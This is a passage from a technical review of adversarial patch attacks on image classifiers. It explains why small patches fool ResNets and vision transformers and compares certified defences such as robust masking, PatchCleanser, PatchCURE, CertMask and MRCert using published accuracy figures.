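By this rule, a patch that covers 3% of the image and changes those pixels by the full range from 0 to 1 would have about the same effect as noise of 0.03 on every pixel, four times the amount that Goodfellow and colleagues used. Godfrey and colleagues didn't test the rule on patches, though. They scattered the altered values across the image instead of gathering them in one place. Scattered values fall within every unit's field, even in a BagNet, so the experiment shows how the effect depends on k but doesn't test reach or the width of the field.

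### Where trained networks depart from the linear unit

Trained networks weight some pixels more than others. Luo and colleagues trained a ResNet on CIFAR-10, whose images are 32 pixels wide, and found that the effective field didn't fill the image even though the receptive field was 74 pixels wide. A patch near the centre of a wide field therefore has more effect than the equal-weight calculation suggests, and a patch near the edge has less. If ResNet-50's influence were spread evenly over a square 142 pixels wide, twice the effective radius, a patch inside that square would shift the unit by 1,521c/142, or about 10.7c, which is more than 3.1c but less than 17c.

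The inputs aren't independent either, because neighbouring pixels tend to have similar values. With equal weights, similar inputs reinforce one another, so the weights would have to be even smaller to keep the output's variance at 1, which would weaken the patch further in a wide unit. But trained kernels have both positive and negative weights and often respond to differences between neighbouring pixels, so the calculation doesn't show how much correlation matters in practice.

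The most important assumption is that the unit is linear. If the whole network were linear, reach would hardly matter. An average of weighted sums is also a weighted sum of the pixels, and with equal weights throughout, BagNet-17 and ResNet-50 would both weight the pixels almost evenly. Relative to the score's normal variation, the patch would shift both final scores by about the same amount, roughly 6.8c, whether it acted strongly on 7% of the units or weakly on all of them. Reach makes a difference only if the network has some nonlinearity, such as a limit on how far any one feature can move.

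The output of a ReLU network changes linearly with its input until a unit switches on or off, which changes the slope. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that the slope changes more often along the direction of a fast-gradient-sign attack than along a random direction, which contradicts the assumption that the network is linear around each image. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues nevertheless found that a linear approximation predicted the damage from faint noise well. Both findings concern much smaller changes to each pixel than a patch can make, so neither shows that the approximation holds for patches.

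## If most units barely notice the patch, why does the prediction change?

A patch can fool ResNet-50 even when many of the network's local predictions stay correct. One explanation is that a few local features near the patch take extreme values and dominate the average. Yu and colleagues developed this idea into a mathematical account of universal patches.

### Why a few values can control an average

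The breakdown point of a statistic is the share of values that someone must alter to move it as far as they like. *Reducing Certified Regression to Certified Classification for General Poisoning Attacks* (2022) gives this as 0 for the mean, since altering one value is enough, and 50% for the median. *MedBN* (2024), a paper on networks that keep adapting after training, proves a similar result for batches of data that contain malicious samples. In its proof, k of N values that lie L above the mean of the rest raise the overall mean by kL/N. An attacker who reaches fewer positions can therefore compensate by moving each one further.

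Averaging protects against random noise. *Unlocking Noise-Resistant Vision* (2025) shows that averaging k values with independent Gaussian noise divides the variance of the noise by k. Over 49 positions, the typical error would shrink to a seventh of its size because many of the errors cancel. The changes from a patch are much less likely to cancel because the attacker has trained the patch to favour one class.

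### The trade-off between reach and force

Let the margin at a position be the evidence for the correct class minus the evidence for the attacker's class. Suppose that all N positions have the same margin m on the clean image, and that the patch lowers it by d at k positions and leaves the rest alone. Ignoring the constants b, the average margin becomes

(Nm − kd)/N

The attacker's class wins once this is below zero, which requires

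d > Nm/k

| Positions changed, out of 49 | Shift needed at each |
|---|---|
| 1 | more than 49m |
| 12 | more than about 4.1m |
| 20 | more than about 2.5m |
| 49 | more than m |

The rows for 12 and 20 positions match the approximate numbers of extra wrong local predictions that Xiang and colleagues found on ImageNet and ImageNette. A shift just above m makes the wrong class win at one position. If the patch did only that at 12 positions, the average margin would fall by about a quarter and the final prediction would still be correct.

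Those 12 positions must therefore shift much further, or other positions must also lose some of their margin without changing their local predictions. If the other 37 each lost half their margin, the 12 would need to shift by only about 2.5m each.

Real margins aren't equal, but the formula still works if m is the average margin over all positions and d is the average shift over the changed ones, since only the totals matter. In BagNet-17, a patch covering 3% of the image reaches at most 49 of 676 positions, so the average shift would have to exceed 13.8m to change the prediction. Small receptive fields make the attack harder, but they can't rule it out unless the size of the shift is limited.

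### Why a universal patch needs very large features

Yu and colleagues start from gᵢ, their estimate of how much the patch changes the local feature at position i. This is the sum of the pixel changes, weighted by the unit's effective receptive field. It is largest near the patch and falls off quickly with distance.

They then ask what the average requires. Let uᵢ be the clean local feature at position i and dᵢ the change that the patch causes. Let w_o and w_t be the weights for the original class and the target class. If the constants b are small enough to ignore, the target outscores the original class when

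Σᵢ (uᵢ + dᵢ) · (w_t − w_o) > 0

On the clean image, the features support the original class far more than the target, so Yu and colleagues treat the clean support for the target as zero. This leaves

Σᵢ dᵢ · (w_t − w_o) > Σᵢ uᵢ · w_o

The left side is the advantage that the patch gives the target, and the right side is the clean evidence that it must overcome.

Three further assumptions turn this into a condition on the lengths, or norms, of the vectors:

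- The weight vectors of the two classes are perpendicular, which is approximately true in common networks, and the target's is no longer than the original's. If they are equally long, w_t − w_o is √2 times as long as w_o.
- Each change dᵢ points in the most effective direction, so it contributes √2‖dᵢ‖‖w_o‖, where ‖ ‖ means length.
- Each clean feature points exactly along w_o, so it contributes ‖uᵢ‖‖w_o‖.

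Dividing both sides by ‖w_o‖ gives

√2 · Σᵢ ‖dᵢ‖ > Σᵢ ‖uᵢ‖

Since ‖dᵢ‖ is roughly proportional to gᵢ, the largest change must satisfy

R = max ‖dᵢ‖ / mean ‖uᵢ‖ > (N/√2) · (max gᵢ / Σᵢ gᵢ)

R is the largest change in any local feature divided by the average length of a clean one. Let K = Σᵢ gᵢ / max gᵢ, the number of positions that would produce the same total change if the patch affected each at full strength. The condition then becomes R > N/(√2K), which has the same form as d > Nm/k. With 49 positions, R must exceed about 0.7 if the patch affects all of them equally and about 35 if it affects only one.

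Yu and colleagues tested the prediction on ResNet-50 using Karmon and colleagues' method, with patches covering 5% of the image at random locations. They calculated a minimum ratio of 2.2 from the measured effective radius of 71 pixels, and the actual ratio exceeded this minimum for 99.2% of the images. A rough calculation gives the same minimum. The units are 32 pixels apart, so a circle with a radius of 71 pixels contains about 15.5 of their centres, and 49/(√2 × 15.5) is about 2.2.

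This "lower bound" is an estimate, and a successful patch could fall below it. Real clean features don't point exactly along the class weights, so the patch has less evidence to overcome than the formula assumes. If the clean features supplied only half the assumed evidence, the minimum would fall to 1.1. Real patches don't push features in the ideal direction either, which raises the minimum again. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that neither limit is generally reached and rely on the agreement with experiment. A stricter test would also check whether the ratio is below 2.2 when patches fail.

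The large changes build up gradually through the network. ResNet-50 has four main groups of layers, and the average ratio at the end of each was 1.05, 1.80, 2.98 and 3.39. For the shallower layers, Yu and colleagues used the average change at the centre of the patch instead of the largest change anywhere, because those feature maps are less smooth. This choice may make the early ratios somewhat lower.

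They also give a mathematical reason to expect large changes before the final layer. If the output of a convolution has long vectors at the patch, its input probably does too, because inverting a convolution usually spreads a signal only a short distance. With random kernels, the average distance was about the kernel's width.

### Do successful patches need extreme values?

Xiang and colleagues also found extreme values in the class evidence when they plotted a histogram of all values above 20 in attacked ImageNet photographs, separated into the true class and the wrong one. The patches tended to create extremely large evidence for the wrong class, and the results for ImageNette and CIFAR-10 were similar. The histogram combines all positions, so it doesn't show whether the large values are near the patch. Yu and colleagues' measurements show where the largest changes are, but they measure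 the length of a feature vector, which doesn't show which class it supports. Together, the findings fit the idea that a few positions near the patch supply much of the wrong evidence.

Han, Xu and colleagues (2021) tested in *ScaleCert* whether an attack can succeed without such values. They first ranked positions in a network's first layer by total activation and selected the top 200. These formed a single cluster in about 75% of patched images, whereas more than 75% of clean images had over three clusters. They then trained patches with a penalty for large first-layer activations. As they increased the penalty's weight from 0 to 0.01, the attack's success rate fell to 7.9%, while their detector's success rate fell only to 82.1%.

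This suggests that patches depend on strong activations, but penalizing first-layer activations also limits the contrast and patterns a patch can contain, which could weaken it even if extreme values played no special role. The experiment tests only one way of training a less conspicuous patch.

Research on object detectors is consistent with this. Rossolini et al., in *Defending from Physically-Realizable Adversarial Attacks Through Internal Over-Activation Analysis*, introduced Z-Mask, a defence that looks for patches by finding clusters of abnormally strong activations in shallow and deep layers. Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, tested Z-Mask against attacks designed to evade it. The attacks were ineffective, they argue, because suppressing the strong activations also weakens the patch.

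Even so, Z-Mask gave only moderate protection. Zheng and colleagues measured how well 11 detectors found people, using average precision, a score from 0 to 100. Across all detectors and attacks, Z-Mask raised the score from 30.7 to 56.7, while the best of the nine defences tested reached 76.5. Strong activations may be hard for an attacker to avoid, yet still not reliable enough for a defender to use them to remove every patch.

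### Clipping long feature vectors

If a few long vectors dominate the average, shortening them should weaken the attack. Yu and colleagues do this with feature norm clipping, which replaces each local feature uᵢ with

uᵢ · min(1, αM/‖uᵢ‖)

where M is the average length of all the vectors in that feature map and α is a constant chosen by the defender. With α = 1.1, a vector three times the average length shrinks to 1.1 times the average but keeps its direction. Shorter vectors stay the same.

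The researchers added clipping after each block of layers in trained networks. They then ran the training data through the networks again to update the statistics for batch normalisation, a step that rescales values inside the network. Clipping adds no learned weights and increases ResNet-50's computation by about 5%.

The table gives ImageNet accuracy before and after clipping with α = 1.1. The researchers trained the patches against the clipped networks, so the attacker had full knowledge of the defence.

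| Network | Clean images | Brown and colleagues' attack | Karmon and colleagues' attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.1% → 73.3% | 0.3% → 59.6% | 0.3% → 59.5% |
| Inception v3 | 77.9% → 74.3% | 0.4% → 59.6% | 0.3% → 59.0% |
| MobileNet-V2 | 71.6% → 65.5% | 4.7% → 49.5% | 4.8% → 48.9% |

Clipping restored most of the lost accuracy but lowered accuracy on clean images by 2.8 to 6.1 percentage points. Hayes's defence, which locates and removes the patch, kept 32.3% accuracy under the first attack on ResNet-50 but reduced clean accuracy to 42.4%.

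Changing the patch's shape tested the explanation further. A long, thin patch spreads its influence over more positions, so it should need less influence at each one and be harder to stop by clipping. With α = 1.0, ResNet-50's accuracy was 58.3% under a square patch and 55.4% under a patch four times as wide as it was high, a small difference in the expected direction. Accuracy fell further, to 50.6%, when the attacker made a separate patch for each photograph. Yu and colleagues' derivation doesn't cover such patches, and they don't explain why clipping still works fairly well against them.

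Clipping also has a weakness, because its limit is based on an average. If one of 49 vectors is 100 times as long as each of the others, the average length is about three times that of the others. With α = 1.1, clipping then cuts the long vector to about 3.3 times their length instead of 1.1 times. Clipping after every block makes it harder for such a long vector to build up, and in the results above, the attacks didn't get around clipping in most cases.

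In later tests, the benefit of clipping depended heavily on the network. *DIFFender* (2023), a paper proposing a different defence, reports gradient-based attacks on 512 photographs that the undefended networks had classified correctly. With clipping, Inception v3 kept 61.3% accuracy under Brown and colleagues' attack and 64.8% under Karmon and colleagues' attack, close to the original results. A Swin transformer kept only 6.3% and 7.4%, barely more than without a defence. The paper attributes this to clipping's design, which was meant for the feature maps of convolutional networks.

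In the same paper's face recognition test, clipping lowered accuracy from 56.3% to 39.8% under an attack that optimises both the content and position of the patch. The paper suggests that face recognition relies on crucial local features and that clipping disrupts them. Long vectors can carry useful information, so clipping them may also remove evidence for the correct answer.

### Where this explanation meets the receptive-field argument

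Both explanations depend on reach, but Xiang and colleagues measure it by the full receptive field, whereas Yu and colleagues use the effective receptive field and argue that the patch leaves most features largely unaffected. The number of local predictions that changed in Xiang and colleagues' experiment fits the effective field better.

The two explanations disagree more clearly about what makes a small patch powerful. Clipping raised ResNet-50's accuracy under attack from 0.3% to 59.6%, even though the patch still lay in all 49 receptive fields. If wide reach were enough, clipping should have made little difference. This is strong evidence that the size of the changes matters, though it doesn't show that reach is irrelevant.

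A wider effective field increases K, which lowers the minimum ratio that Yu and colleagues predict. But it may also make each unit harder to push, as with the linear unit in the previous section, so we can't tell from the formula alone whether widening the field helps the attacker overall.

The number of positions a patch can affect matters more when there is a limit on how far each one can shift. In the equal-margin example, if no position could shift by more than 3m, the patch would have to change at least 17 of the 49 positions. A patch that could affect only 12 would fail however carefully the attacker designed it. Without the limit, it could succeed by shifting each of those 12 a little further.

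## Does shrinking the receptive field stop patches?

If small patches are powerful because receptive fields are wide, a network with narrow fields should resist them. BagNet, the variant of ResNet-50 with narrow fields, can be used to test this, although Brendel and Bethge built it to make a classifier's decisions easier to explain. BagNet classifies a photograph by which small features occur in it, regardless of how they are arranged.

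A network with a small receptive field can still recognise most ImageNet photographs. Brendel and Bethge report that BagNet-33 put the right class among its five best guesses for 87.6% of them. Accuracy on the single best guess falls more as the field narrows. Xiang and colleagues measured it at 56.5% on ImageNet for BagNet-17, compared with 76.1% for ResNet-50.

### Narrow fields with a plain average

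A square patch covering 2% of a 224×224-pixel photograph is about 32 pixels wide and affects at most 36 of BagNet-17's 676 positions. But BagNet averages the outputs from all positions without limiting how far a patch can shift each one, so it has no provable robustness on its own, as Xiang and colleagues note.

Narrow fields also make a network depend more on large values of class evidence. Xiang and colleagues restricted all class evidence to between 0 and 5 and measured accuracy on clean ImageNette photographs. ResNet-50 lost 0.6 percentage points, BagNet-33 lost 3.1, BagNet-17 lost 8.0 and BagNet-9 lost 18.7. They explain that a network with narrow fields gets only a few local predictions right, so those few must have large values to decide the outcome. A narrower field reduces the patch's reach, but it also makes the patch's evidence harder to distinguish from ordinary evidence by size.

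None of this shows that real patches fool an undefended BagNet as often as they fool ResNet-50. Because pixel values are limited, each local feature has a maximum value. Only an attack could show whether a patch can raise 36 of these features enough to fool the network.

### Clipping and voting

A guarantee becomes possible once the defender limits what each position can contribute. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2020), in *Clipped BagNet*, did this by clipping BagNet's class evidence. As Xiang and colleagues describe the method, it replaces each value u with

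tanh(0.05u − 1)

where tanh is an S-shaped function whose output always lies between −1 and 1. At a position within the patch's reach, the worst outcome is −1 for the right class and 1 for a rival, a difference of 2. If the patch can reach k positions, it can therefore contribute at most 2k to the rival's lead. The defender adds up the evidence at all the other positions, and if the right class leads there by more than 2k, no patch of that size can change the prediction. For BagNet-17 and a 2% patch, k is 36, so the right class needs a lead of more than 72 over the other 640 positions, or about 0.11 per position.

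Derandomised smoothing, introduced by Levine and Feizi in 2020, uses votes instead of scores. The version that Xiang and colleagues tested takes every possible 25-pixel-wide band from a 299-pixel photograph and classifies each one separately, so each band is in effect a narrow receptive field. Each band adds one vote for its top class, or none if its confidence is below 0.2, so an extreme score counts no more than a narrow win. A 2% patch is about 42 pixels wide and touches about 66 bands. Each band that switches its vote from the winner to the runner-up narrows the lead by two, so the patch can't overturn a lead of more than 132 votes.

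Both guarantees depend on the width of the receptive field through k. In ResNet-50 the patch affects all 49 positions, so there is no unaffected evidence to give the right class a lead, and neither clipping nor voting could provide a guarantee.

In Xiang and colleagues' comparison on ImageNette with a 2% patch, voting gave higher provable robust accuracy than clipping but slightly lower clean accuracy. Clipped BagNet had a provable robust accuracy of 60.9%, meaning that for 60.9% of test images no patch of that size can cause an error. Derandomised smoothing, which uses voting, raised this to 79.1%, with a clean accuracy of 92.1% compared with 94.9% for Clipped BagNet.

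### Robust masking

Neither method uses the fact that the affected positions must lie next to one another. PatchGuard, the defence that Xiang and colleagues built on BagNet, does use it. Its aggregation step, robust masking, treats each class separately:

1. Set all negative evidence for the class to zero.
2. Slide a window across the class's evidence map and find the place where the evidence inside it adds up to the most. The window is as large as the biggest block of positions a patch can reach, which is 6 by 6 for a 2% patch on BagNet-17.
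3. Remove the evidence in that window and add up the rest.

The class with the highest remaining total wins.

To see why this works, let e be a wrong class's evidence inside the block that the patch reaches, and t its evidence everywhere else. The attacker controls e but not t. The algorithm removes the window with the most evidence, so it removes at least e. At most t of the total t + e remains, however large the attacker makes e.

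The attacker can reduce the right class's evidence inside the block to zero, but no lower because of the first step. The algorithm then removes another window from what is left. If the right class's remaining evidence still exceeds every wrong class's t, wherever the patch might be, no patch of that size can change the prediction. The defender can check this on a clean labelled image without making a patch.

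Suppose a row has eight positions, the patch reaches two adjacent ones, and each position gives 3 points to "dog" and 1 point to "cat". The clean totals are 24 and 8. The attacker removes the dog evidence at the two positions the patch reaches and raises the cat evidence to 100 points at each. A plain sum is now 18 for dog and 206 for cat. Robust masking removes the two inflated values from the cat's total, leaving 6. It also removes another two positions from the dog's total, leaving 12, so the prediction is still "dog".

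Removing a window barely lowers accuracy on clean images. When Xiang and colleagues removed a 6-by-6 window from BagNet-17's map at every possible position, average accuracy on ImageNette fell from 95.9% to 95.8%. The defender also doesn't need to know the patch's exact size, only an upper bound. With a window designed for patches covering 4.5% of the image, 86.0% of images were provably safe from a 1% patch, compared with 89.0% for a window designed for 1% patches.

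### What happens as the field gets narrower

Xiang and colleagues applied robust masking to all three BagNets. The table shows their results on ImageNette with a 2% patch, and the number of positions the patch can affect according to the window formula.

| Network | Positions within reach | Clean accuracy, undefended | Clean accuracy, defended | Provable robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BagNet-33 | 64 of 576 (11.1%) | 97.2% | 96.3% | 86.0% |
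| BagNet-17 | 36 of 676 (5.3%) | 95.9% | 95.0% | 86.7% |
| BagNet-9 | 25 of 729 (3.4%) | 92.5% | 91.8% | 82.8% |

Reducing BagNet's receptive field from 33 to 17 pixels raised provable accuracy by less than a point, and reducing it further to 9 pixels lowered it by almost four. Xiang and colleagues argue that a wider field improves clean accuracy but also widens the gap between clean and provable accuracy, because the patch reaches a larger share of the features. Their figures fit this for the two wider networks, with a gap of 10.3 points for BagNet-33 and 8.3 for BagNet-17. But the gap rises to 9.0 points for BagNet-9, even though a patch reaches the smallest share of its features. With fields that narrow, the evidence left after losing two windows is probably too weak to guarantee a correct prediction.

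On full ImageNet, the loss of clean accuracy is much larger. BagNet-17 with robust masking had a clean accuracy of 54.6%, which is 21.5 points below that of an undefended ResNet-50, and a provable robust accuracy of 26.0% against a patch covering 2% of the image. Nearly all of the loss in clean accuracy comes from the narrow receptive field, since BagNet-17 without any defence is already 19.6 points below ResNet-50.

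The training method also mattered a great deal. Xiang and colleagues reached 26.0% provable accuracy by building the worst-case analysis into training. With conventional training, the same architecture had almost the same clean accuracy, 54.4%, but a provable accuracy of only 13.3%. Both networks had receptive fields 17 pixels wide, so field width alone doesn't determine provable accuracy.

### What a provable accuracy of 0% means

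Robust masking has an optional threshold T. The algorithm removes a window only if it holds more than a share T of the class's evidence. At T = 0 it always removes one, and at T = 1 it never does. An attacker can now try to stay just below the threshold. In that case e is at most T of the total t + e, which means that the total is at most

t/(1 − T)

| Threshold T | Clean accuracy | Provable robust accuracy |
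|---|---|---|
| 0 (always remove a window) | 95.0% | 86.7% |
| 0.6 | 95.5% | 38.7% |
| 0.8 | 95.5% | 6.2% |
| 1 (never remove a window) | 95.5% | 0% |

These are Xiang and colleagues' figures for BagNet-17 on ImageNette with a 2% patch. The receptive field is the same in every row, yet provable accuracy falls from 86.7% to 0%. This is the clearest evidence that a narrow receptive field supports a guarantee only when combined with secure aggregation.

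The 0% in the last row means the analysis can't prove that any of the images is safe from a patch, but an actual patch might still fail on many of them. The 0% arises because the formula divides by a number that approaches zero as T approaches 1, so the limit on the wrong class's evidence grows without bound.

The same caution applies to any provable accuracy. For BagNet-17 on ImageNet, the proof covers 26.0% of images, and the network misclassifies 45.4% even without a patch. The network classifies the remaining 28.6% correctly without a patch, but nobody has shown whether a patch can change the prediction.

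### Protecting a network with wide fields

*PatchCleanser* provides a guarantee without small receptive fields. It masks parts of the image and leaves the classifier unchanged, so it works with an ordinary ResNet or a transformer. If a mask hides the whole patch, the patch can't affect any unit, however large that unit's receptive field is.

The defender doesn't know where the patch is, so the set of masks must include at least one that covers it wherever it is. For a patch p pixels wide and masks placed every s pixels, each mask must be at least p + s − 1 pixels wide. On a 224-pixel photograph with a 32-pixel patch, six mask positions along each side, or 36 masks in all, are enough if the masks are 64 pixels wide and placed every 33 pixels.

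One round of masking isn't enough to find the right answer. Suppose the photograph shows a dog and the patch makes the classifier predict "cat". The classifier predicts "dog" under the mask that hides the patch, but the patch remains at least partly visible under most of the other masks, and those predictions may all be "cat". A majority vote would then be wrong. Trusting the one prediction that disagrees would also be unsafe, because the attacker could design the patch so that the classifier predicts "fox" under one of the other masks.

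The algorithm uses a second round of masking to choose between "dog" and "fox". For every first-round mask whose prediction differs from the majority, it keeps that mask in place and adds each of the 36 masks in turn. If the first mask hides the patch, all the two-mask images should be classified as "dog". If it doesn't, one of the second masks will hide the patch and change the prediction from "fox" to "dog". The algorithm returns a minority answer only if the prediction stays the same with every second mask. If no minority answer passes this test, it returns the majority answer. It skips the second round if the first-round predictions are unanimous.

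The guarantee holds for any clean image that the classifier gets right under every possible pair of masks. With 36 masks there are 666 pairs to check, counting a mask paired with itself. Given that condition, the algorithm has only three ways to return a wrong answer, and *PatchCleanser* rules out each of them:

- A unanimous wrong answer in the first round is impossible, because at least one mask hides the patch and gives the right answer.
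- A wrong minority answer can't survive the second round, because at least one second mask hides the patch and contradicts it.
- A wrong majority answer can't win by default, because the right answer would then be in the minority, and the second round would confirm it.

If any pair of masks gives a wrong prediction, the procedure marks the image as "possibly vulnerable" and does not count it as proved.

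On ImageNet, PatchCleanser does far better than defenses that use narrow receptive fields. The table gives figures from *PatchGuard* and *PatchCleanser* for a patch covering 2% of the image. The figure for PatchCleanser on a ResNet comes from *CertMask*.

| Defence | Receptive fields | Clean accuracy | Provable robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clipped BagNet | narrow | 49.5% | 7.1% |
| Derandomised smoothing | narrow | 44.4% | 14.0% |
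| Robust masking with BagNet-17 | narrow | 54.6% | 26.0% |
| PatchCleanser with a ResNet | wide | 81.6% | 53.0% |
| PatchCleanser with a vision transformer | wide | 83.9% | 62.1% |

Part of the gain comes from a better classifier. The ResNet in the fourth row has a clean accuracy of 82.3% without a defence, compared with 76.1% for the ResNet-50 in Xiang and colleagues' experiments. But the defence also provides a proof of robustness for a larger share of the images classified correctly. Provable accuracy is 65% of clean accuracy for PatchCleanser with a ResNet, compared with 48% for robust masking with BagNet-17.

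This is a serious objection to the claim that a network needs narrow fields to withstand patches. It doesn't refute the explanation of why undefended networks fail, because PatchCleanser ensures that some predictions come from images without the patch. Narrow fields similarly leave some positions inside the network out of the patch's reach. Both guarantees depend on having evidence that the patch can't affect and a rule that stops the affected evidence from outweighing it.

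### Field width and computing cost

PatchCleanser has to run the whole classifier at least once for every mask. Robust masking runs the network once and then does some quick arithmetic on the result. Xiang and colleagues timed robust masking at 16.6 milliseconds per image, compared with 12.1 for BagNet-17 alone. Derandomised smoothing, which classifies every band separately, took 387.9 milliseconds, so narrow receptive fields don't guarantee speed.

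Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2023) estimate in *PATCHCURE* that many defences with strong guarantees need 10 to 100 times as much computation as an undefended network. They argue that the width of the receptive field is the key factor in the trade-off between robustness, accuracy and computation, and their defence, PatchCURE, lets the defender adjust that width.

PatchCURE splits a network into two parts. The first part has narrow receptive fields and runs only once per photograph. A patch can affect only a limited block of positions in its feature map, and the window formula gives the size of that block. PatchCURE then applies PatchCleanser's two rounds of masking to this map instead of to the pixels, and runs the second part, which has wide receptive fields, on each masked map.

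The position of the split determines how much computation the defence needs. If the split comes before the first layer, the method is PatchCleanser. If it comes near the end, the repeated part can be just an average followed by the final classifier, and the defended network runs about as fast as an undefended one. This fast version still had provable accuracy on ImageNet more than 18 points higher than earlier defences with similar speed.

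With the total number of layers fixed, moving the split towards the input gives more layers wide fields. Xiang, Wu and colleagues report that this normally raises both clean accuracy and provable robustness but requires more computation. Wider fields therefore go with stronger guarantees in this family of defences, the opposite of what the receptive-field argument might suggest. The wide layers can safely combine evidence from the whole image because a mask has already removed the patch's influence from the features they receive. Narrow fields mainly save computation, by confining the patch's influence enough for the defender to reuse the first part's output.

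### Certified results from 2025 and 2026

PatchCleanser remained the standard for comparison for several years. In *PatchDEMUX*, Jacob and Xiang (2025) still called it the state of the art for images with a single label, though Xiang had helped create PatchCleanser. They extended it to images with several correct labels by treating each label as a separate yes-or-no question.

*CertMask* reports the highest recent figures, with a clean accuracy of 84.5% and a provable accuracy of 75.5% on ImageNet with a 2% patch. It gives 82.4% and 64.9% for an earlier defence, MSGreedyCutout. CertMask applies its masks in a single round, placing them so that at least k of them cover any possible patch. If the predictions for the masked images all agree, it returns that class. If they disagree and one class appears exactly k times, it returns that class, and otherwise it returns the majority class.

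The theorems in *CertMask* prove that the masks cover the patch as often as intended, but not that the voting rule withstands an attacker who knows it. With k = 6, the setting behind the 75.5%, the formula for the number of masks gives 1,176, of which only six are certain to hide the patch. Suppose that these six and one other mask give the right class, and the attacker controls the remaining 1,169 predictions. The right class then appears seven times instead of six, so the rule falls back on the majority, which is wrong. The theorems don't exclude this case, so 75.5% isn't yet a proven guarantee comparable with PatchCleanser's 62.1%.

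The guarantees above assume a clean image with a known label, but a system in use receives images that may already contain a patch. A defender could instead certify an image if every pair of masks leaves the classifier's own prediction unchanged. In *MRCert*, Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026) prove that this test never certifies an image on which a patch has changed the prediction, provided the clean version would have passed the same test. One of the masks hides the patch and restores the original prediction, so the patched image fails.

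MRCert uses up to four masks at a time and has separate tests for clean and patched images. To certify a patched image, it looks for a mask under which the prediction stays the same no matter which three masks it adds. If such a mask exists, a second patch of the same size couldn't change the result either.

This broader guarantee is harder to satisfy. On clean ImageNet photographs with a 32-pixel patch as the threat, MRCert had 81.3% clean accuracy and 39.5% provable accuracy. In the same comparison, PatchCURE had 81.4% and 53.4%, and a recent smoothing defence had 71.4% and 41.2%.

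Zhou and colleagues also tested 500 ImageNet photographs that they had attacked with 32-pixel patches. The undefended classifier got all of them wrong. PatchCURE classified 62.2% correctly but certified none, while MRCert classified 49.0% correctly and certified 24.8%. These patches were not necessarily the worst possible for either defence, so other patches might lower PatchCURE's 62.2%. But the result shows that provable accuracy can be far below accuracy under an actual attack.

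## Does attention make a network easier to fool with a patch?

A small patch can reach every position in both a vision transformer and a ResNet-50. Every position in the transformer can draw on the whole image from the first layer on, which is why the receptive-field argument predicts that a patch should do unusual harm there. In ResNet-50, all 49 local features have the whole photograph in their receptive fields by the last layer. If transformers are much easier to fool, the cause probably has more to do with how attention weights the positions.

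### How a patch gains attention

A typical vision transformer cuts a 224-pixel photograph into 196 squares, each 16 pixels wide, and turns each into a vector called a token. Each token's output from an attention layer is a weighted average of all the value vectors. The weights come from match scores between the token's query q and every key k:

zᵢⱼ = qᵢ · kⱼ/√d

where d is the number of entries in a key. The softmax function turns these scores into the weights:

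aᵢⱼ = exp(zᵢⱼ) / Σₗ exp(zᵢₗ)

A patch that fills one square controls both the key and the value of that square's token. Changing the value alters what the other positions receive from the token, and changing the key can raise the token's match scores until those positions take most of their average from it.

Suppose that all 196 scores are equal, so each position has a weight of 1/196. If the patch's score then rises by s while the others stay the same, its weight becomes

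eˢ/(eˢ + 195)

This equals one half when eˢ is 195, so the patch needs a score advantage of ln 195, or about 5.3.

| Score advantage | Weight on the patch |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% |
| 1 | 1.4% |
| 3 | 9.3% |
| 5.3 | 50% |
| 7.5 | 90% |
| 9.9 | 99% |

Adding more positions protects the network very little. A 384-pixel photograph has 576 squares, but the score advantage one square needs to get half the attention weight rises only to ln 575, or about 6.4. In global average pooling, each position's share is fixed, so a patch can dominate only by producing very large features, whereas with attention it can supply half of the average even if its value vector has an ordinary length.

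A patch can affect the whole image only if its key matches many queries at once. *Give Me Your Attention* (Lovisotto, Finnie and colleagues, 2022) explains that this is possible when the queries form a cluster far from the keys, because moving one key towards the cluster raises its score with all of them. If queries and keys are intermingled, moving the key brings it closer to some queries and further from others. For example, if keys have 64 entries and every entry of every query is 1, adding c to each entry of the patch's key raises all its scores by 64c/8 = 8c. Adding about 0.66 to each entry is then enough to give the patch half the attention weight.

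Lovisotto and colleagues tested this on artificial data. The attacker could change one token and had to make at least 95% of the queries give it 99% of their attention. A smaller change was enough when the vectors had more entries, when the weights that produce queries and keys were larger, and when the average input was further from zero. Trained transformers tend to meet all three conditions. In the first layer of DeiT-base, a transformer trained only on ImageNet, the query and key weights could stretch a vector by a factor of up to 175, compared with at most 0.8 before training.

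*The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (2020) proves that no constant bounds how much attention's output can change per unit of change in its input, whereas a convolution with fixed weights always has such a bound. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) explains that attention does have a bound for inputs of limited size, but that this bound grows with the number of tokens and the length of their vectors. Pixel values are limited, so the 2020 proof doesn't show that a real patch can cause an extreme change in the output.

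Each layer of a real transformer has several attention heads that compute separate weights, and a skip connection adds their output to the token's existing vector instead of replacing it. A patch that gains half the attention weight at one point therefore doesn't control half the network. Experiments are needed to show whether a patch can do enough damage this way to fool the network.

### Transformers against convolutional networks

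Gu, Tresp and Qin (2021), in *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?*, compared networks of similar size they had trained the same way. DeiT-small, a transformer, had 22 million weights and a clean accuracy of 79.9%, and ResNet-50 had 25 million and 78.8%. They used Karmon and colleagues' method to make a separate patch for each photograph, covering exactly one of the transformer's squares, or 0.5% of the image. Among photographs that both networks classified correctly, the patch fooled DeiT-small on 61.5% and ResNet-50 on 30.6%. With four such patches, the rates were 100% and 87.2%. For a smaller pair, DeiT-tiny and ResNet-18, the rates with one patch were 63.3% and 39.4%.

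*Patch-Fool* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) optimized the patch's position as well as its content. For transformers, it chose the square that received the most attention in the fifth layer, and for convolutional networks, the square where the gradients were largest. One patch reduced accuracy to 6.3% for DeiT-small and 24.0% for ResNet-50. The difference almost disappeared for larger networks, where accuracy fell to 22.1% for DeiT-base and 22.6% for ResNet-152.

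These figures come from attacks that tried only to cause a wrong prediction. Fu and colleagues also added a second goal, increasing the attention paid to the patch. Adding the two goals together made the attack on DeiT-base much weaker, leaving accuracy at 63.5%. When they adjusted the updates so that the goals didn't conflict, accuracy fell to 19.0%, only about three points lower than without the attention goal.

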